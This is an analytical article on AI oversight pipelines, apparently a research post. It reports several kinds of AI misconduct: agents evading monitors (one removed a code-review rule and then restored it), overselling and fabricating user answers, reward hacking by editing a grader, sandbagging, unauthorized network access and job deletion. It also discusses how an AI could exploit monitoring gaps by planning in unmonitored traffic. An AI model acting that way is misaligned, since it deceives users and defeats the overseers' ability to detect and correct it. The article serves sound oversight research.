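A monitor can read part of a session and still miss the misbehavior. If the completion-only monitor samples 5% of outputs, it has a 5% chance of reading any particular harmful one, however long the session is. The prompt-and-completion monitor can also catch a harmful action later, because later prompts include it. If nine exchanges follow the action, the monitor has ten chances to sample it, but it has only one if the action comes last.

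The pipeline had changed little by the summer, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report on the blog ai.rud.is. The sampling rates were the same, although the 0.02% sample was inconsistent, and the prompt-and-completion monitor now used the newer Claude Opus 4.8. About half of all tokens (the word fragments that models process) from agent scaffolds passed through that monitor at some point.

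### What the monitors flag

The completion-only monitor flagged between 72% and 97% of cases in its larger tests, which differed in units and data as described earlier. Anthropic tested two versions of the prompt-and-completion monitor. The early version gave its verdict immediately, and the version in use by April reasoned in writing first.

| Test set | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
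| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks staged by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts with reckless behavior or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Internal test set that includes the three above, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 81% | 87% |
| The same set after 400,000 tokens | 77% | 87% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent without written reasoning | 89% | 94% |
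| SHADE-Arena, agent with written reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 cases in which the agent achieved a secret side goal | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 transcripts judged three times each | 90% | 87% |
| Share of monitored internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version caught more in most tests, but it also flagged more than three times as much ordinary internal traffic, so some of the improvement may come from raising alarms more readily.

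The later version's lowest rate in the table, 5 of 7, comes from the test closest to real misbehavior at Anthropic. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 92%. Even this test may be too easy, because it leaves out cases that nobody has found. It may also include cases that the pipeline itself found, since Anthropic says that people or systems outside the pipeline flagged such transcripts often, which suggests that they did not flag all of them.

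Misbehavior is also harder to detect in long sessions. On MonitorBench Hard, adding 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the misbehavior reduced the later version's detection rate from 87% to 63%. When another 200,000 tokens were added after the misbehavior, the rate fell to 32%. (Anthropic used a very slightly different classifier for these tests.) Anthropic considers the last result less relevant to its pipeline, because the monitor runs many times during a long transcript rather than only once at the end.

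That defense is convincing for the traffic with a 25% sample. The monitor reads one exchange in four on average, so it will probably look soon after a harmful action. With a 0.2% sample, it reads one exchange in 500. If it reads the session at all after the harmful action, it may have to find that action in a transcript with hundreds of later ones. A low sampling rate can therefore reduce first-stage detection as well as coverage, so multiplying 0.2% by a detection rate measured on short transcripts would give too high an estimate.

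### What reaches a person

The second stage removes common kinds of false positive, then uses a tool that summarizes transcripts in layers to find the most worrying actions. It drops 95% of alerts from the prompt-and-completion monitor and sends a researcher around 30 transcript summaries from the rest each week. Across all monitors, Anthropic's researchers review about 50 transcripts a week by hand and escalate some of them.

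Without such a filter, people could hardly review the output. If the first stage flags 1% of exchanges and the filter drops 95% of those, one exchange in 2,000 remains, and the summaries narrow the selection further. But the filter may also drop real misbehavior.

Anthropic tested for this by planting the five staged attacks from its internal exercise in a day of real traffic. The pipeline surfaced four. A filter that kept a random 5% of alerts would surface four or more only about three times in 100,000, so the pipeline clearly separates attacks from most false alarms. But the 95% Wilson interval for the share of attacks that survive it runs from about 38% to 96%, so the true loss could be very small or more than half.

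The second stage may not have lost the missing transcript. The early version of the monitor flagged only four of the same five attacks, so if that version was running during the test, the second stage may have passed on everything it received. Reporting the result separately for each stage would show where the transcript was lost.

On the internal test set with added text, the prompt-and-completion monitor flagged 87% of misbehavior. If it flagged the same share of misbehavior it was certain to examine, and 80% of those flags survived the second stage, roughly 70% of the misbehavior would reach a reviewer. But the second-stage rate is based on only five transcripts, and over its interval of 38% to 96%, the result would vary from 33% to 84%, before any mistakes by the reviewer. Planting 50 transcripts and surfacing 40 would narrow that interval to between 67% and 89%. The 40 surfaced transcripts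 would take up most of a week's manual reviews, but Anthropic could spread them over several months.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test is also incomplete. It did not run a similar test on the second stage of the completion-only monitor. It regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on detection, so the result of four out of five applies only to the filters as they were on the day of the test. It also did not test the whole pipeline on transcripts designed to evade it.

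In real use, the pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside Anthropic, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed. It did not surface two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage flagged both. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of misbehavior, but the company would have liked to see these too.

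The deletions count as successes for the first stage but failures for the pipeline. They also show a problem with multiplying the two stages' rates, because the first stage covered a broader range of misbehavior than the second. An end-to-end rate needs one definition of misbehavior throughout. If that definition were limited to deliberate sabotage, dropping an accidental deletion would be correct.

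When the number of reviews is fixed, the end-to-end rate can also fall as a company uses AI more. Suppose that a misbehaving transcript would rank 40th among a week's alerts. If researchers read the top 50, someone will see it. If the company's use of AI doubles and the mix of alerts stays the same, the transcript will rank around 80th and nobody will read it, even though the monitor and the filter are as accurate as before. According to ai.rud.is, there were still about 50 manual reviews a week in August.

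Anthropic has not published a recognition rate for these reviews, but it has reported detections lost at human review in a related system. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check training environments, the tasks on which a model practices, for flaws such as opportunities to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed a correct flag as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

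A case the pipeline misses may still be noticed in other ways. Anthropic points out that employees review much of the code and research its models produce, that it has separate systems for detecting cyberattacks, and that customers complain about strange behavior. The company's total chance of noticing a case is therefore higher than the pipeline's end-to-end rate. These other routes work better for a broken program than for a subtly misleading research result, and Anthropic says their value varies greatly with the kind of risk.

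### Incidents that the pipeline never saw

Anthropic's most serious known incidents happened where the pipeline had little or no coverage. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, and Anthropic says the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse.

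These incidents went unnoticed for months. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest of the three dated from April and that Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

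The completion-only monitor's 96% on SHADE-Arena does not apply to transcripts the monitor is never run on. Anthropic had reported in April that the offline pipeline did not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or most evaluations. But the company kept records of all the training sessions and most of the evaluations, so they could be searched later.

ai.rud.is gives a different explanation, that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful. The summary names an incident at AISI as the main reason for the higher rating, and AISI was running its own tests, while the 0.2% rate applies to Anthropic's internal traffic. Anthropic's own account is that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, in some cases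 in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

The search for more incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. To work quickly, it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

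Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence about incidents involving internet access, because the search was very broad and internet access leaves clear traces. It provides little evidence about misbehavior that doesn't involve the internet.

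Wider coverage alone would not have caught every incident. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the transcripts, and they caught every incident except the one with Claude Mythos 5, which worries the company most. New monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behavior reliably. But Anthropic built its live monitoring for evaluations in response to these incidents, so catching them is weaker evidence that the monitoring works than catching unfamiliar cases would be.

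Gaps in coverage also affected ordinary work. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor offline monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs, which people discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The first stage had at least flagged the two earlier deletions.

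A developer may also believe that it has coverage when it doesn't. According to the same summary, for almost a year, until April 2026, a setting disabled the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology requests from people whom Anthropic's vendors had hired to give feedback on its models. The setting also prevented any record of what those classifiers would have flagged. In that time, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges. A later search of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse. These classifiers look for misuse by people, but a monitor of AI behavior could fail in the same way, and the lack of alerts would then look like good behavior.

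By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. The sampling rates from April and August therefore probably understate its current coverage, but the announcement doesn't include newer rates.

### Can an AI choose the unmonitored traffic?

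Anthropic argued in April that the gaps in its monitoring were probably more like a fixed reduction in the detection rate than a weakness that Mythos Preview would exploit. If so, monitors that read 80% of an AI's work miss about a fifth of the misbehavior they would otherwise catch. They would miss all of it if the AI knew which work they read and misbehaved only in the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring.

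When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these, which suggests they didn't know about them. The evidence is weaker if a model wants to exploit a weakness, because it would then have a reason not to name it.

The METR staff member who attacked the prompt-and-completion monitor spent three weeks testing the pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them and says none was as severe as those it already knew about. METR (2026) reports that this researcher, acting in place of an AI, defeated the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

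This is a good argument when a model has to plan in writing that a monitor reads. It is weaker if the model can plan without writing much down, or in an unmonitored session. It also depends on what "current models" could do in June 2026, when METR made the judgment. Monitoring the planning matters as much as monitoring the attack, because an AI that plans in unmonitored traffic may write very little about the plan when it acts.

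METR was more critical in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

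The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not check the monitoring data itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. METR says Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change during the publication process. If METR is right about the withheld examples, an outsider who multiplies the published rates will get too high a result.

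The last step is deciding what to do after recognition, and Anthropic hasn't measured that either. It expects its investigations to identify blatant misalignment once someone raises a case, but says they may not reliably catch subtler forms where the evidence is ambiguous.

### OpenAI's coverage

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar outside test of the system that watches OpenAI's own agents for misalignment. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the system from July 21 to August 11, 2026. They had access to the company's code, the monitors' prompts and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They focused on what share of agents' work the system monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it, and they wrote a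 61-page report for OpenAI.

*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. For internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. For agents using the Responses API, which lets other software call OpenAI's models, it was roughly 75% to 94%. The Responses API estimate covers models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and METR considered it substantially uncertain in both directions.

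The Codex figure alone would make monitoring coverage look better than it is. Only 0.8% of Codex traffic is unmonitored, compared with 6% to 25% of API traffic. Suppose the API carries only a tenth of agent traffic and Codex carries the rest. Unmonitored API traffic would then be 0.6% to 2.5% of all traffic, and unmonitored Codex traffic would be about 0.7%. The API could therefore contribute anywhere from about as much unmonitored work as Codex to more than three times as much.

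Eligibility for monitoring is only the first of the four steps. If OpenAI's other three rates matched those in the invented example, the end-to-end rate would be about 57% for Codex and between 43% and 54% for the API traffic. OpenAI's newer system has three automated layers before a person sees a case, so it may lose cases at more points. If each layer passes on only what it flags, and flags 90% of the real misbehavior it receives, about 73% reaches a person.

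These coverage figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's sampling rates. METR estimated how much of OpenAI's traffic the monitoring system could examine, while Anthropic stated what share of each kind of traffic its monitors sample. A company could make 99% of its traffic eligible for monitoring and sample little of it, or sample everything from a few tools and leave the others out. Only the share of misbehavior that a monitor actually reads can go into the formula.

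The outside test also found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to Cross. OpenAI told METR that it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR has not checked the fixes. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, and the researchers examined it only as it stood up to and including July 21, so their estimates don't measure its current coverage.

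## How many alerts would a monitor raise each day?

A filter that drops 95% of alerts leaves 50 a day if the monitor raises 1,000, and 50,000 if it raises a million. To work out how many alerts to expect, let N be the number of cases the monitor examines each day, b the base rate (the share of those cases that are misbehavior), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then:

daily alerts = N × [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

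The first product in the brackets gives the real catches and the second gives the false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is the first product divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Precision doesn't depend on volume, because the number of cases cancels out. A company with a hundredth of the traffic gets a hundredth of the alerts, with the same proportion of true and false ones.

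Suppose a company's AI systems produce 50 million transcripts a day and 500 of them contain misbehavior, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A monitor with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2% catches 300 of the 500. It also flags 2% of the other 49,999,500, producing about 1 million false alerts. Only about one in 3,300 flagged transcripts contains misbehavior.

Five such monitors, if they err independently, have a pooled detection rate of 99.0% and a pooled false positive rate of 9.6%. They catch 495 of the 500 and raise 4.8 million false alerts. That is 195 more catches than one monitor makes, with about 19,500 extra false alerts for each additional catch.

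| Monitors pooled | Catches per day | False alerts per day | Extra false alerts per extra catch, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.00 million | 3,300 |
| 2 | 420 | 1.98 million | 8,200 |
| 3 | 468 | 2.94 million | 20,000 |
| 4 | 487 | 3.88 million | 49,000 |
| 5 | 495 | 4.80 million | 120,000 |

The number of false alerts per extra catch averages 19,500, but it rises quickly as monitors are added. The fifth monitor adds about eight catches and 920,000 false alerts. If the monitors all miss the same cases and only their false alerts are independent, the company gets the 4.8 million false alerts and still catches only 300 cases.

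### Why so few alerts are real

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. Axelsson (2000) described it for intrusion detection systems, which search computer records for signs of a break-in. The paper's title refers to the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive result.

Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1%. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Axelsson concludes that, in intrusion detection, an alarm means little unless the false alarm rate is extremely low, perhaps lower than some systems can achieve.

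The calculation is easier in odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a given transcript in the example contains misbehavior are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, d / f. For the single monitor, this ratio is 30, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 3,333. For the five pooled monitors, the ratio is only 10.3, because pooling raised the false positive rate by a larger factor than the detection rate.

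The next table applies the same monitors to traffic with different base rates.

| Share of transcripts with misbehavior | Precision of one monitor | Precision of five pooled monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 91% |
| 2% | 38% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% (the example) | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Tests of monitors often use about as many misbehaving cases as harmless ones, as in the first row. Someone who reads only the test results would conclude that nearly every alert is real.

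Shenoy and colleagues make this adjustment for their human auditors of AI safety research. About half of the research projects in the study were sabotaged, and 30 of the auditors' 47 flags (64%) were right. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, they would flag about 55 sabotaged projects and 3,435 unsabotaged ones in 10,000 audits, so 1.6% of flags would be right. Because that is barely above the 1% base rate, a flag would be a weak reason to stop a project.

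The base rate can also change which of two monitors a team should prefer. The full AI auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* caught about nine percentage points more of the unsafe sessions than its cheaper version, but flagged 11.8% of safe sessions instead of 5.9%. The study's test set had slightly more unsafe sessions than safe ones. There, 89% of the full auditor's flags were correct, compared with 94% of the cheaper version's, so the difference looks small. In the 50-million example, the full auditor would catch about 44 more unsafe sessions a day and raise about 2.9 million more false alerts, or 68,000 for each extra catch.

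Detecting more cases raises precision very little when misbehavior is this rare. If the single monitor in the example caught all 500 cases and its false positive rate stayed at 2%, its precision would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%. At a detection rate of 60%, the monitor could raise only 300 false alerts a day if half of its alerts were to be real. That is a false positive rate of 0.0006%, or six in a million.

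A rate that low is also hard to verify. A developer would need to test the monitor on about 500,000 harmless transcripts, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below six in a million. The reviewed part of METR's (2025) MALT dataset had 1,014 harmless transcripts. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.3%. At 0.3%, it would raise 150,000 false alerts a day in the example.

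### Is 50 million transcripts a day realistic?

The 50 million is an assumption, but counts published in 2026 give a rough sense of scale. About 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 with the biology classifiers disabled, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 exchanges a day, or eight per person.

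If each person had eight exchanges a day, about six million people would produce 50 million exchanges. A transcript can hold many exchanges, so 50 million transcripts would take more people, about 62 million if each transcript held ten exchanges. People hired to talk to a model may also use it more than ordinary customers do. But software can start agents without anyone typing, and one agent can start others, so the number of users doesn't limit the number of transcripts.

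Anthropic's search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and similar work, or less than ten days of traffic at the example's 50 million a day. That volume therefore seems plausible for everything a large developer's models do, though it may be too high for the agents a company runs internally. With one million transcripts a day and the same base rate, ten would contain misbehavior. The single monitor would catch six of them and raise 20,000 false alerts.

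### How common is misbehavior in real use?

Precision depends far more on the base rate than on the volume, and the base rate is harder to determine. Zhang, at the research organization Transluce, measured two kinds of unstaged misbehavior in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents.

- **Overselling success** means giving the user an overconfident, misleading or false account of the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done.
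- **Monitor evasion** means weakening the monitoring or review of the work without the user's permission.

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Flagrant cases were blatant and persistent, or contained evidence of malicious intent. Serious consequences included destructive actions that are hard to reverse and unreviewed code going straight into production.

In one severe case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and recorded the answers as the user's decisions. In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent removed the rule requiring someone to review code before it joined the main version, added its own code, and then restored the rule.

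The sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, and the results were very different.

| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline rate of around 2% for each behavior therefore describes SWE-chat. The rate for each across both sources is about 1.1%. Even within SWE-chat, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Zhang suggests that this user's sessions contained unusually explicit rules for code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. A company can't assume that either rate applies to its own traffic.

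These rates also depend on how well the AI judge that produced them worked. Claude Fable drafted detailed instructions for the judge from a description of each behavior and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers reviewed and rewrote them. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small human-labeled set. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, and used the disagreements to revise the instructions. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

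Most of this checking looked for false positives. A second model that examines only severe verdicts can't find severe cases the judge missed, and Zhang notes that misleading omissions were particularly hard to spot. The judge also needed strong evidence in the transcript itself, which would tend to make the count too low.

The alert formula shows how errors by the judge would affect the result. If q is the share of sessions it flags, then q = b × d + (1 − b) × f, and solving for the base rate gives:

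b = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 1.9% of sessions and detects 80% of severe cases. If it never flags a session wrongly, 2.4% of sessions are severe. If it flags 1% of harmless sessions, 1.1% of sessions are severe, and more than half of its flags are mistakes.

The judge marked 0.0% of the 3,671 sessions from Transluce as severe monitor evasion, which after rounding means at most one session. Its false positive rate on that traffic is therefore probably below 0.2%. The rate could be higher on SWE-chat, where sessions with complicated review rules are harder to judge, but false positives probably still don't explain most of the 1.9%.

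If 1.9% of the 50 million daily transcripts contained severe monitor evasion, there would be 950,000 cases a day. The single monitor would catch 570,000 of them and raise about 981,000 false alerts, for a precision of 37%. Even a perfect monitor would raise 950,000 alerts. With behavior this common, false alarms are no longer the main difficulty, and a company would do better to find and fix the causes than to read every case.

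The 500 cases in the example represent a much rarer behavior. Anthropic's April figure for Claude Mythos Preview's dishonesty about overstepping its limits was less than 0.0002% of completions. If each transcript had five completions and the cases were spread evenly, that would be less than 1 in 100,000 transcripts, close to the rate in the example. Deliberate sabotage could be rarer still. A company that monitors for several behaviors needs a separate calculation for each, because a single precision figure for all of them would mostly reflect the common ones.

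### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for unauthorized access, published in September 2026, gives real alert counts at a very low base rate. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review, and the search found no others as serious as the four known incidents.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, because one of them involved four runs against the same target. If each run left one transcript, the base rate was 1 in 69 million. After the first stage, it was 1 in 1.3 million. The first stage had made the remaining transcripts 52 times as likely to contain an incident, which is a larger likelihood ratio than the example monitor's 30, and yet nearly all of its alerts were false. (Its job was to find internet access, which can be harmless, so many of the flags may have been correct in that narrower sense.)

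Such a first stage would have flagged too many transcripts for people to read. To leave them 1,000, Claude, as the second stage, would have had to clear all but one in 9,200. The search would then rely almost entirely on the second stage to tell misbehavior from harmless activity, so its reliability would depend largely on how well Claude did this.

Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search would find unknown ones. Even if the four were independent, the 95% interval for the search's detection rate would run from 40% to 100%. They weren't independent, since all four happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of setup mistake, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it began the search.

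A narrower search reduces false alerts but can miss real cases. The earlier scan behind Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) could raise at most about 141,000 alerts, because it covered only that many transcripts. But the selection of those transcripts left out the fourth incident.

The transcript can also mislead the reviewing model. Anthropic's new offline monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because that model's written reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. METR noticed a similar weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. A second stage with this weakness would drop the alerts in which the agent had a convincing excuse, and running it again wouldn't help much.

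### AI auditors and their false alarms

METR made that observation while investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the evidence, or about $300 per transcript. Investigating each of the million daily false alerts in the example as thoroughly would cost about $300 million a day, although most transcripts are far shorter.

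The investigation prompted *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which tests how well AI models can do such work. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's monitoring tests on the MALT transcripts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged to keep the results comparable, and added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for real users. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

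At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that its code shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the grading function so every answer would pass.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a November 2026 news report that appears to describe the same study, gives a detection rate of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of detection rates from 71% to 81% on sandbagging. METR's best detection rate for reward hacking had been 87% at a false positive rate of 5%. If the 98% was measured at the same false positive rate, a newer model can't explain the improvement, because METR had already tested GPT-5. Different test cases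 or scoring would be a more likely explanation.

OpenTools also gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. By the formula, a monitor with a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% would have that precision if 3.3% of transcripts contained misbehavior. At a base rate of 2%, the false positive rate would have to be 3% for the same precision. Both base rates are far higher than the 1 in 100,000 of the example, where the first monitor would catch 490 cases a day and raise 2.5 million false alarms, or about 10 million for every 2,000 real catches.

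Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, because trying to catch more cases brings more false alarms. They consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is on average.

That is right for common behavior. Suppose an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.5% of transcripts. The base rate formula gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%, without anyone deciding which flags are real.

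Estimating how often rare misbehavior occurs requires knowing the false positive rate almost perfectly. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same auditor would flag 5.00075% of transcripts, compared with 5% if there were no misbehavior. If the auditor's false positive rate were 5.01% but the company believed it was 5%, the company would estimate about 14 times the actual amount of misbehavior.

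## How many alerts can people review well?

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alert and works six hours a day can review 36 alerts a day. In the 50-million example, the single monitor's million daily false alerts would require about 27,800 reviewers, and the 4.8 million from five pooled monitors would require about 133,000. Pooling adds 195 catches a day, so each extra catch would require a day's work from roughly 540 more reviewers.

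Ten minutes is probably too short for a long transcript. People who audited AI safety research for sabotage had 90 minutes per project and still missed most of the planted flaws. At 90 minutes per alert, a reviewer would finish four a day, so reviewing the single monitor's alerts would take 250,000 people.

A company can also start from the number of transcripts its staff can review. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 a week by hand. If the company in the example could review only 50 of its 350 million transcripts a week, its monitors and filters could together pass on at most one harmless transcript in 7 million. At that rate, harmless transcripts would fill all 50 reviews, leaving no time for the week's 3,500 real cases. Even if every review went to a real case, the end-to-end detection rate couldn't exceed 1.4%, however good the monitors are, unless one catch led investigators to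 others.

Anthropic's 50 reviews cover its internal use of AI, which probably produces far fewer than 7 million transcripts a week. At that volume and the same base rate, one false alert per 140,000 harmless transcripts would be enough to fill all 50 reviews. Even with no false alerts, 50 reviews could cover at most 50 of the week's 70 cases.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

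Suppose 1,000 reviewers can handle 36,000 alerts a day and 40,000 arrive. The backlog grows by 4,000 a day, reaching 120,000 after 30 days and 1.46 million after a year. If the reviewers take the oldest alerts first, an alert that arrives on day 30 waits more than three days, and one that arrives after a year waits about 41 days. The backlog keeps growing until the company hires more reviewers, raises the alert threshold or discards alerts.

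Long waits begin before the team reaches its capacity, because alerts arrive irregularly and reviewers can't use a quiet hour to read alerts that haven't come in yet. Take one reviewer who needs ten minutes per alert on average, and let u be the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely (technically, if they follow an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is

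wait = 10 minutes × u / (1 − u)

The wait is 10 minutes when a reviewer is busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90% and 16.5 hours at 99%. A large team with a shared queue has shorter waits, but they also grow without limit as the share of time reviewers are busy approaches 100%.

A delay in review matters more when the harm happens quickly. A three-day wait may do no damage if an agent planted a flaw in code that the company will release next month, but if the agent deleted files, the reviewer can only find out what is gone. An agent that makes one attempt an hour could also make about 80 more before anyone reads the first alert.

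Many computer security teams already have more alerts than they can read. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports more than 3,000 alerts a day per enterprise, which would occupy about 83 people at ten minutes per alert. Two-thirds of teams can't keep up, and in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) cites a survey of 1,450 specialists that found 63% of alerts go unhandled. Vectra AI, which conducted the survey, sells detection tools and so has an interest in a high figure.

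### Do people miss more when misbehavior is rare?

With the single monitor, about one alert in 3,300 is real, so a reviewer who reads 36 alerts a day would see a real case about once every 93 working days. With the five pooled monitors, the reviewer would see one about every 270 working days, which is more than a year's work.

Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that time showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all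 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

The radiologists also flagged fewer healthy cases in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference could be due to chance. A monitor with a stricter threshold would likewise catch fewer real cases and raise fewer false alarms. The two settings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

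Other studies found larger effects. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. In the smartphone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used millions of searches. The game results suggest that finding common targets doesn't keep people alert to rare ones, so a reviewer who often catches agents overselling their work might still miss deliberate sabotage.

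The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

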